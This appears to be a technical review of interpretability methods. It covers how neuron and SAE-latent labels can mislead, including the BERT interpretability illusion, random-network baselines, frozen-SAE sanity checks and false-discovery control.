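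Such a neuron is easy to build with a positive weight from a neuron that detects one thing and a negative weight from a neuron that detects another. It will respond most strongly when the first thing is present without the second. The researchers give the example of a motion detector, modelled on the fly's visual system, that responds to rightward movement only if there is no leftward movement. Its top examples all show rightward movement and no leftward movement, so an interpreter will label it "rightward movement" and miss that leftward movement suppresses it.

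To see whether ordinary image networks contain such neurons, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit in a network's final feature layer. They pasted a small patch into a corner of each image and measured the average activation again. The patches were random, taken from the images that activated the unit most, or taken from those that activated it least.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
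|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In the two older networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, the least activating patches removed most of the activation and random patches removed little. The result was less clear for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where a random patch accounted for about two fifths of the drop. The definition of an encoded absence sets no minimum effect size, so a unit counts even if a concept inhibits it only slightly, which makes encoded absences easier to find.

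One channel in ResNet-50 responds to features of Border collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another breed. This helps the network tell similar dogs apart. The label "Border collie" would be correct but would leave out the suppression, which no collection of Border collie photographs would reveal.

Hesse and colleagues trained a network to classify skin lesions using images in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. They then applied a standard correction that discourages the network from using the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The corrected network still correctly classified only 17% of malignant lesions shown with a patch, apparently because it had learned to treat the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising the use of this second cue as well raised the figure to 43%.

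### New words for machine concepts

The sentiment neuron is a more ambiguous case. In 2017 OpenAI reported that the activation of a single neuron in a language network correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues accept that "sentiment" isn't a bad label at first glance, but they expect the neuron to differ systematically from what people mean by the word. They do not measure any such difference, and base their expectation on the general premise that people and machines divide up the world differently even where their concepts seem to coincide.

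Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for the concepts networks use, which they argue would weaken confirmation bias because people assume by default that something with an unfamiliar name differs from the things they know. For example, calling a neuron's concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind researchers that its meaning is still an open question.

They also show that a model can acquire a new word. They added a word to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma and trained only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one experiment, the word was meant to stand for Gemma's own idea of a good response, as measured by the scores Gemma gave its own answers. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for a response that was extremely not good, it refused, saying it could not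 provide unsafe recipes. The responses Gemma scored lowest were often refusals. Few people would think of a refusal as the opposite of a good recipe, so the new word differed in meaning from the English "good". The difference in average scores was modest, at 3.8 against 3.2 out of 5.

This experiment doesn't test whether new words make interpreters less biased. Someone who reads "sentiment-M" may think "sentiment" and forget the M. A wholly invented word avoids that problem, but newcomers will need it explained, again in ordinary words. A better test would give two groups of researchers the same unit, with a familiar name for one group and an invented name for the other, and compare how soon each group noticed the inputs that did not fit.

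Another objection is that existing language is sufficient. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long enough description may exist for any concept, but reply that people could hardly discuss houses if they had to define a house each time. The addition network gives some support to both sides. Mathematicians already had the language to describe it exactly, and the label cos(2π·14a/113) is short. But nobody could have written that label without first thinking of waves, and McCracken and colleagues still found it useful to coin the term "approximate coset".

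The difficulty would be greater if people could not understand some machine concepts at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if the network relies on it and people cannot understand it even with effort and good explanations. The waves and the AlphaZero concepts were unfamiliar, but they are not alien by this definition because people came to understand them. Under their principle of explanatory optimism, people can understand everything (in the strong form) or most things (in the weak form) important to the behaviour of an intelligence in some class of explanatory complexity.

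They present the principle as a conjecture, offer no arguments that it is true, and leave the definition of the class to later work. They claim that interpretability research needs at least the weak form, since researchers could not explain a network whose main concepts they could not understand. Successful case studies provide only limited support for the conjecture, because they include only concepts that researchers were able to understand.

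### Whether capable networks converge on shared concepts

Some researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close without any new words. They reason that the world has one set of regularities, which any system that predicts it well must find. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) cites a 2024 version of this argument, usually called the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different types of models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The measurements used to support it compare which inputs each network represents as similar.

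Perhaps the best evidence that machines arrive at human concepts comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess from only the rules, with no human games to copy. According to work that Nanda and colleagues cite, it acquired many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 steps of training and reinvented human opening theory by about step 60,000. Concepts that players worked out over centuries and AlphaZero found independently are probably good ways to think about chess, so an interpreter is right to give them a high prior.

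The same program also had the concepts that the four grandmasters had to learn. This fits the reply of Hewitt and colleagues, who agree that the gap between human and machine concepts may have seemed to narrow as machines approached human ability. They expect it to widen as machines surpass that ability, because people do not yet have concepts for what they cannot do. They add that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that people have no way to reason about them.

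Networks can also agree with each other on concepts that people do not use. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises work by Štefánik and colleagues which found that language models from different families share wave-like representations of numbers, which people do not use when they add. If networks do approach a common representation of the world, it may include much that is foreign to us.

Networks do not always converge on the same representation. *Convergent Evolution* reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, whether the representations of numbers contain waves depends on how the model splits numbers up. A model that has to produce a long answer in three-digit pieces must solve additions modulo 1,000, and it develops circular representations. A model that produces the answer in one piece can use several strategies, and its representation depends on the training algorithm and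 on chance.

Even for addition modulo 113, researchers have disagreed about whether networks learn the same algorithm. Later work found some networks that add the angles of two points on a circle ("clocks"), others that average the points ("pizzas"), and some that do both. McCracken and colleagues argue that all of these use a single abstract algorithm, which narrows down the answer by combining several approximate cosets. Both descriptions can be right, because whether two networks use the same concept depends partly on how much detail the description includes.

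Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, explain why it would be surprising if networks converged on human concepts. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate, which training does not require of a network. People also face many different tasks, whereas a network with a single classification task can rely on shortcuts. Finally, dropout, a common training method, penalises reliance on any one neuron, which encourages a network to spread a concept over many of them. These arguments are strongest for the image classifiers of that period. The first two are weaker for language models, which learn from human communication and have to deal with almost every subject people write about. The dropout argument is about single neurons, and a concept spread over many neurons could still correspond to a direction in activation space.

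### Why the cases give no rate

One well-decoded network is enough to show that units with unfamiliar functions exist, but these cases cannot show how common such units are, because researchers did not choose them at random. Nanda and colleagues chose a task small enough to decode completely, and it happened to have an existing mathematical theory. Schut and colleagues set out to find concepts that were new to people. The months question is interesting mainly because the obvious guess was wrong, and a study that found a unit doing what everyone expected would attract less attention.

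Selection also works in the other direction, because researchers can only report the concepts they have decoded, and those are likely to be the easier ones. Before Nguyen reordered the numbers, the multiplication network would have seemed to have no clear concepts. No one can tell how many units that now seem polysemantic or meaningless also use concepts that researchers have not decoded.

To estimate how often a model's units use concepts people would not have guessed, researchers would need to decode a random sample of units as thoroughly as Nanda and colleagues decoded their network. Nanda and colleagues could run every possible input through the network and compare each result with their prediction. For a unit that responds to English text, researchers could test only a sample of the possible inputs.

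## The BERT experiment on changing the source of examples

The choice of sample can also change the label. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this in their 2021 study of BERT, which introduced the term "interpretability illusion". Neuron 221's top examples from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a second corpus, its top examples were sentences that described historical events and gave their dates, and in a corpus of novels they shared a third pattern. Anyone who read only one of these lists would have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it, but no obvious concept covers all three.

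### How the experiment worked

The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT and recorded the final layer's representation of each whole sentence, a list of 768 numbers. For each neuron they took the ten sentences in a corpus that activated it most. Two annotators read each set of ten and noted any patterns.

The annotators also read comparison sets, some containing the top sentences for a direction with randomly drawn weights and others containing sentences picked at random from a corpus. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or a random selection, so they could not look harder for patterns in the top examples.

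| What the annotators read | Sample | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for neurons | 25 neurons | 80% |
| Top sentences for random directions | 33 directions | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 sets | 14% |

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. If each neuron represented one concept, they should have found the same pattern in every corpus that contained the concept.

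### Random directions look as meaningful as neurons

Annotators found a pattern in the top sentences about as often for random directions (0.82) as for neurons (0.80), even though a randomly drawn direction has no particular role in the network. By Bayes' rule, finding a pattern gives no reason to think that a neuron is a special unit of the network.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks represent more features than they have dimensions, note that the BERT paper reports no confidence intervals. With samples of this size, the true rates for neurons and random directions could easily differ by ten percentage points in either direction. The gap between top sentences and random sentences is much less likely to be due to chance. The 14% rate is about four of 29 sets, and even if the true rate were 30%, it would be far below 80%.

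That gap also shows that the annotators mostly saw real resemblances among the sentences at the top of a direction. It is a mistake, though, to conclude that the direction stands for what those sentences share. A program can draw any number of directions, and if about four in five of them seem to mean something, very few of those meanings can be separate concepts that BERT uses. This is a problem for the view that every direction in BERT has a meaning.

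### Differences between annotators

The annotators differed in how readily they saw patterns, with averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 reported patterns per direction. Some of this difference may come from which sets they received, since only two people read each set.

The criterion for a pattern, three sentences out of ten, is also easy to meet by chance. If one sentence in ten in a corpus has some property, a random set of ten will contain at least three such sentences about 7% of the time. Many properties are about this common, such as mentioning money or beginning with "How do I", and an annotator who notices any of them can report a pattern. The 14% rate for random sentences is therefore unsurprising and doesn't mean the annotators were careless.

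### Three causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The first is that common corpora contain only a narrow range of the sentences that English allows. Sentences from different corpora also occupy largely separate regions of BERT's representation space, so the highest activation within each corpus occurs in a different region.

The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. If x and y are the representations of two sentences and v is a direction, the difference between their activations is

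v · x − v · y = v · (x − y)

which is small whenever x and y are close. So if one question about a song has an extremely high activation, other questions about songs will probably have high activations too, and several of them will appear in the top ten. This holds for any direction v, which is why random directions produce patterns as well.

The third cause is annotator error, where people report patterns that are not there. Only this cause involves human prior bias, and it appears to be the smallest of the three, judging by the results for random sentences. If annotators found accidental patterns in top sentences as often as in random ones, about a sixth of the patterns they reported would be accidental.

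### A constructed example in two dimensions

The first two causes are enough to produce the illusion even if the reader makes no mistake. Suppose a network represents each sentence as a point with two coordinates, and a unit's activation is the first coordinate. The sentences in each of three corpora form tight clusters by topic, with the topics invented for this example.

| Corpus | Topic of the cluster | Position | Activation |
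|---|---|---|---|
| A | Questions about songs | (3, 0) | 3 |
| A | Questions about cooking | (1, 4) | 1 |
| B | Battles and their dates | (2, 5) | 2 |
| B | Descriptions of rivers | (0, 1) | 0 |
| C | Farewells in novels | (4, −5) | 4 |

If every cluster has at least ten sentences, the top ten in corpus A are all about songs, the top ten in B are all about battles, and the top ten in C are all farewells. Each list is coherent, but the three labels are unrelated. The points for these sentences are also far apart, with second coordinates of 0, 5 and −5, but the unit's activation doesn't depend on that coordinate.

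Further testing within one corpus would not reveal that the label is incomplete. Suppose we count the unit as active above 1.5 and all the clusters are the same size. In corpus A, the label "songs" has 100% precision and 100% recall. Over all three corpora, its precision is still 100%, but its recall is 33%, because battles and farewells also activate the unit.

A direction chosen at random also gives a list with a single topic, and the topic changes with the corpus. With the weights 0.6 and 0.8, for instance, the activations in corpus A are 1.8 for songs and 3.8 for cooking, so an interpreter would label the direction "cooking". In corpus B they are 5.2 for battles and 0.8 for rivers, so the label would be "battles". A list from corpus A would mix topics only if its two clusters had nearly equal activations. With the weights 2 and 1, for example, both have an activation of 6. Almost every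 other direction gives a list with a single topic.

Real clusters overlap and BERT's space has 768 dimensions, so real lists are less tidy. The annotators found no pattern in about a fifth of the top sets in the BERT study.

### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

A pattern in the top examples can extend to the rest of the data to different degrees, and Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three cases.

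- A **global** concept goes with the unit's activation in any corpus.
- A **dataset-level** concept goes with it throughout one corpus but not in others.
- A **local** concept describes only sentences in one region of the representation space, such as those at the very top.

In the constructed example, "songs" is a dataset-level concept in corpus A because the activation separates songs from everything else. If corpus A had a second cluster of questions about songs at (−1, 2), these would have lower activations than the questions about cooking. "Songs" would then be only a local concept, but the top ten would not change, and a reader who saw only the top ten could not tell any of these cases apart.

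To look for global concepts without relying on annotators, the researchers checked whether the frequency of a token such as "song" steadily rises or falls as a neuron's activation increases. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed this pattern, but only 1.9% did so in all four corpora.

The paper's chance rate of 1.7% is for one corpus, so it is the wrong baseline for the 1.9% of pairs that changed steadily in all four. It comes from sorting the sentences into five levels of activation and putting the token's five frequencies in random order, since 2 of the 120 possible orders rise or fall all the way. A steady change in all four corpora would be much rarer by chance. Even if the corpora were independent and each had the observed rate of 23% to 30%, only about 0.3% to 0.8% of pairs would pass in all four. So a few neurons probably do follow something that holds across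 corpora, though it may be quite dull, since a steady change in the frequency of a comma would also count.

### What the study leaves open

The experiment covered 25 neurons in one layer of one model. The experiment's age matters less than the kind of unit it examined. These neurons are entries in the 768-number output of BERT's last layer, and the network's design gives little reason for any single entry to have its own meaning. Neurons inside a feed-forward layer are different, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. It is therefore less surprising that random directions match neurons in BERT's output than it would be inside a feed-forward layer.

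The activations also belonged to whole sentences, whereas for most units that researchers label today, they can see which token produced the activation. Knowing the token rules out many accidental patterns. If a latent is active only on the word "return", an interpreter is less likely to be misled by ten example texts that all come from news reports.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) replied directly to the BERT study in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They examined "next-token neurons" in the GPT-2 and Pythia language models. The output weights of these feed-forward neurons closely match the representation of one token, so a high activation makes the model more likely to produce that token next. The researchers argue that such neurons are more likely to behave consistently across corpora. The argument is reasonable, mainly because they identify the token from the weights rather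 than from examples. It does not extend to the many units whose weights match no particular token.

Neo and colleagues' other argument is that they took their examples from the Pile, a large collection that includes code, books and academic writing. For each neuron, they selected the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most strongly. They then counted how many parts of the Pile contributed to each of 50 sets of prompts. Every set included prompts from at least two parts, and the median was four. But a set with 19 prompts from one part and one from another would also count as coming from two parts. Neo and colleagues concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation only in one kind of text.

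### The same image neurons with two sets of labels

A study of image networks comes closer to repeating the experiment. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label the neurons of a classifier that recognises 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 annotated images) and once with Pascal (10,103). They compared the two labels for the 123 neurons that responded strongly to some concept in both collections.

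About half of the neurons received very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). Small changes, such as from "plant" to "potted plant", did not count. With ADE20k, seven neurons received the label "pool table". With Pascal, the same seven received "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "TV monitor".

These neurons might be polysemantic, with each collection revealing a different meaning. To test this, the researchers looked for neurons that responded strongly to both of their labels. Only 7 of the 69 did, even though a Network Dissection score above 0.04, a low threshold, counted as a strong response. The score is the area where the neuron's active region overlaps the marked object, divided by the total area the two cover. Many of the labels were therefore poor descriptions even of the collection they came from. Neuron 257, for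 instance, was labeled "tent" in ADE20k with a score of 0.042 and "bus" in Pascal with a score of 0.279.

The collections differ both in what their images show and in which objects the annotators marked. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal lying on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues also used each collection to find the direction that best detects a given concept. The two directions for a concept were nearly perpendicular on average, with a cosine similarity of 0.078, although each detected the concept reasonably well in its own collection.

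Network Dissection uses all of a neuron's strong activations in a collection rather than ten top examples, and it takes labels from a fixed list of concepts, so they don't depend on an interpreter's imagination. The labels still changed, which suggests that narrow data alone can produce conflicting labels.

### SAE latents on four corpora

SAE latents might avoid the problem if each has only one meaning, as intended. The closest test so far is *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each of four corpora: the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and code from GitHub. A language model explained and scored latents from Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B on each corpus.

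They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. It is 1 if every latent keeps its score when the corpus changes, and about 0 if a latent's score on one corpus gives no information about its score on another. Values under 0.5 are usually considered poor. They also calculated it for new random draws of examples from the same corpus.

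| Score | Pythia, change of corpus | Pythia, new draw | Apertus, change of corpus | Apertus, new draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| Detection | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Agreement across corpora was poor for every score. One innocent explanation is that a latent for legal phrases should do well on the Pile and badly on GitHub code. But van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. The ten latents with the highest simulation scores on the Pile had less overlap with the ten highest on C4 than two random selections would have. (With about 250 latents, two random selections of ten share fewer than one latent on average, so this means only that there was no useful overlap.)

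However, a new draw from the same corpus often changed the scores as much as a new corpus did, and for detection on Apertus it changed them more. Only fuzzing was clearly less stable across corpora than across draws. Most of the disagreement may therefore be estimation error, and the experiment cannot show how much changing the corpus adds to it.

The explanations were worded similarly from one corpus to another. This is the most encouraging result for SAE latents, because the labels for BERT's neuron 221 had nothing in common. But the study measured similarity automatically, by comparing numerical representations of the explanations. This method can rate "questions about songs" and "questions about battles" as similar even though the important difference is the topic. Having annotators read the top examples from each corpus, as in the BERT study, would test the consistency of the explanations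 more directly.

As in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, the corpus affected how many latents had any examples to read. In the sample, 258 Pythia latents were active at least once on the Pile and 215 on Wikipedia. Requiring ten activating examples excluded 51% of the Apertus latents.

### Using more than one corpus

The natural remedy is to use more text from more sources. Based on the BERT study, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends choosing the data carefully or confirming an explanation on several datasets. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that explains polysemantic neurons in models such as Llama-3.1-8B, takes its strongly activating texts from a million chatbot conversations and a large collection of web pages.

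The result depends on how the corpora are combined. In the constructed example, merging the three corpora and taking the top ten would give only farewells from novels, since these have the highest activation. The merged corpus would suggest one label that seemed certain, just as each small corpus did. Taking a separate top ten from each corpus would reveal the conflict between songs, battles and farewells. *Circuit Insights* (2025) addresses the same difficulty in units with several kinds of trigger. Its method samples from the whole range of activations and groups the samples by the parts of the network that produced those activations.

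Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using data similar to the network's training data, and offer a way to measure the similarity. They removed the scene classifier's last layer and trained a new one on images from a single collection to reproduce the original answers. The new layer matched 75.7% of the answers when trained on ADE20k and 63.7% when trained on Pascal. Both collections therefore fail to cover a good deal of what the classifier does.

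This advice would not have prevented the illusion in BERT. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia articles, and a corpus that resembled them would still contain very different regions. Shi and colleagues point out that testing a description on other text can rule it out if it holds in only one corpus, but cannot show that the model uses the direction.

Real text may also use only a small part of a neuron's range. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) used activation maximisation to measure how strongly BERT's neurons can respond when the input need not be a real word. For 924 neurons across all 12 layers, the average maximum was 42.5. Each neuron's strongest response to a real word from BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 averaged 1.3, or 3% of that.

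The artificial inputs did not resemble any word; their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, lower than that between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15). Baeumel and colleagues conclude that an explanation based on the most activating word misses most of what a neuron encodes. That conclusion follows only if an explanation has to cover inputs that BERT never receives in normal use. The experiment also tested only one word at a time, so whole sentences might come closer to the maximum activation.

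## Comparisons with untrained networks and random features

Eight years before the BERT study, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported patterns in random directions of image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a network trained to read handwritten digits and collected the test images that most strongly activated single units. The top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for another shared a straight diagonal stroke. The top images for random directions in the same layer also shared features, such as a loop at the lower left. They found similar results in AlexNet, which classifies photographs. They concluded that the layer as a whole carries the meaning, and that single units are no better for studying it than random combinations of units.

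Their evidence was a few rows of images judged by eye. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the comparison with a measurement. It applied a random rotation to one of AlexNet's layers, which turns every unit into a random combination of the original units but keeps all the information in the layer. The rotated units matched annotated concepts significantly less well than the original ones. Both findings can be true, because the top images of a random direction usually share something, but single units in AlexNet come closer to the concepts that people have names for.

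### The logic of a null model

A random direction is one kind of null model, a comparison case known to lack the structure in question. The reasoning follows from Bayes' rule. If E is the fact that a unit has a convincing explanation, then

odds of "learned" after E = odds before E × P(E | learned) / P(E | not learned)

Suppose a method finds convincing explanations for 80% of the units in a trained network. If it also does so for 80% of the units in a network that has learned nothing, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and a convincing explanation doesn't change the odds that a unit reflects something learned. If the rate in the untrained network is only 20%, a convincing explanation increases those odds fourfold. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the method on both networks.

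What the comparison tests depends on which part is random.

| Random part | Part that stays trained | What equal results would show |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in a layer | The network | Single units are not special |
| The network's weights | The SAE, and sometimes the token embeddings | Convincing explanations don't require a trained network |
| Part of an SAE | The network and the rest of the SAE | Convincing explanations don't require a fully trained SAE |

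### SAEs on networks with random weights

The most detailed test with random weights comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

- **Trained.** The ordinary model.
- **Step 0.** The model's weights as they were before training began.
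- **Re-randomised.** Random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
- **Re-randomised except embeddings.** The same, but the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at its input.
- **Noise control.** The trained model, but with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

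For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen latents and then scored the explanations by fuzzing. Each score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen text with correct marks above one with incorrect marks. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect scoring gives 1.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The control shows that the score can be low when there is nothing to explain. The comparison also suggests that the score depends on each token having a fixed vector, because the random versions had these vectors and their latents scored well without any trained layers, while the control had trained weights but no fixed vectors.

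Heap and colleagues first circulated this work as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and revised it for a conference in 2026, with a new title that attributes the problem to the scores rather than to SAEs. They argue that a high average score does not show that SAEs have found anything extra in trained models, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra.

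### What training changed

To look for differences that the scores had missed, the researchers measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. If pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation on its top examples that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the entropy rose from earlier to later layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way.

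One latent from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to the word "trainers". Its three strongest examples concern trainers at a tennis club, "task trainers" used in simulation, and Asics running shoes. Llama explained the latent as "nouns denoting people who train others", along with units of measurement and abbreviations for technologies. Another latent, from a re-randomised model, responds to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Llama described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Llama attributed a meaning to both latents, although each responds to a spelling. Human prior bias is the same tendency in people.

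In the random models, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its explanation usually scored. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some latents responded to many tokens and still had accurate explanations. These latents are the best sign of learning in the study, but they are hard to see in the average score because latents that respond to only one token are easy to explain, and the random models have many of these.

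The gap between trained and random models was also wider at 70 million parameters than at 6.9 billion. This fits an earlier result that Heap and colleagues cite as a contrary case. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

In another contrary case, SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because a concept such as "serendipitous" appears rarely and has its own word, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare and has no token of its own. If they are right, a random network should look less interpretable wherever the input is not already divided into meaningful pieces.

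### Why random networks look interpretable

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that text already has the structure SAEs look for, and random layers preserve it. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list of features, nearly all zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. If the layer multiplies its input by a random matrix W, the output is

Wx = (WD)z

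The features in z are the same and just as sparse. Only their directions have changed, so an SAE trained on the output may still find them.

The second hypothesis is that random networks strengthen this structure or even create it. To test this, the researchers generated artificial data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, along with Gaussian noise without these features. They passed both through a small random network with a nonlinear step. SAEs could rebuild the original structured data with much sparser activations than the original noise. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, which suggests that the outputs of a random network are fairly sparse whatever the input. Ordinary word vectors also became easier to rebuild sparsely after passing through a random network.

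The researchers leave open which effect matters more. The noise control gives some reason to favour the first, at least for labels. A network may turn noise into something sparse, but the result has no stable connection to words, so an explainer has nothing to describe. But that control used trained layers, so it does not test the second hypothesis directly.

### Sentiment in a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows the problem with an even simpler analysis. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged each sentence's token vectors in each layer. They found each layer's principal components, the directions in which these averages vary most, and correlated the sentences' positions along them with sentiment (positive or negative). Some correlations had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at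 least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no relationship.

With enough components, such results are inevitable. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about 50 of 1,000 components unrelated to sentiment would pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it to 0.00005 here. The researchers deliberately applied no correction, to show what a careless analysis produces, and they do not expect the correlations to remain significant after correction.

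A simple classifier trained on the same random activations also predicted the sentiment of new sentences with some success. Correcting for the number of tests does not address this result, because the activations may contain information about sentiment. A random network still receives different vectors for "awful" and "wonderful", and some of that difference reaches every layer. The appropriate comparison is with other random networks rather than with guessing.

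For this purpose the researchers repeat an analysis on B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

A comparison with 20 random networks can give a p-value as low as 1/21, or about 0.048, which is below 0.05. The study used 100. Every layer of pretrained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. Only the middle layers predicted parts of speech significantly better than the random networks did. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment that was hidden by averaging the tokens.

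A third test, on Pythia-160M, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the last trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. This comparison separates what the embeddings already contained from what the later layers added.

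### SAEs with random parts

Another comparison uses a trained network but leaves part of the SAE random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compares fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds. A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can adjust a latent's threshold but not the direction that activates it.

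To test labels, the team sampled 200 latents from each SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini described each latent from up to 15 of its top-activating texts, then used the description to predict which of 100 texts activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

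The figure of 0.88 is less surprising than it looks. A label describes when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, and in the soft-frozen SAE the encoder is free to learn. The decoder can learn a good deal too. If r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, the rule allows

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

so v can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction that training has chosen. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in size. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature direction lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match by luck, but not a partial match through learning.

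The frozen encoder is therefore the better null model for labels. Its latents are random directions with a learned threshold, much like the random directions in BERT, and they score clearly worse than trained latents. But 30% of the sampled latents still score above 0.7. If the sample is representative, that would be about 22,000 of the 73,728 latents in an SAE of this size. A researcher who picks out the most striking ones will find many that seem meaningful. For example, one label from the frozen SAEs is "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which sounds like a learned concept.

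Korznikov and colleagues also compared the SAEs on three other scores. Explained variance measures how well an SAE rebuilds the original activations. Sparse probing measures how well the best single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing measures how cleanly changes to latents alter one fact without altering others. These are the results for one type of SAE on Gemma:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
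|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The claim in the paper's summary that frozen SAEs match trained ones relies on the best frozen result for each score, and no single frozen SAE achieves them all. Across several models and layers, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing and in 20 of 30 for causal editing, even with only three training runs per SAE. The results better support the claim that an SAE can get most of its score even when part of it has learned little or nothing.

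An experiment with artificial data shows more directly that SAEs can score well while learning the wrong latents. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

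### Controlling false discoveries

A researcher who searches thousands of latents for ones related to a concept has the same problem as the one who correlates hundreds of components with sentiment. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses it by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected latents that are false finds. The method gives every latent its own null model:

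1. Generate an artificial copy of each latent, called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but contain no information about sentiment beyond what the originals provide.
2. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from the originals and the copies together.
3. For each latent, calculate W, the size of the classifier's weight on the original minus the size of its weight on the copy.
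4. Select the latents with W above a threshold t.

For a latent with nothing to contribute, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones are above t. The method chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number of latents at or below −t) / (number at or above t) ≤ 0.1

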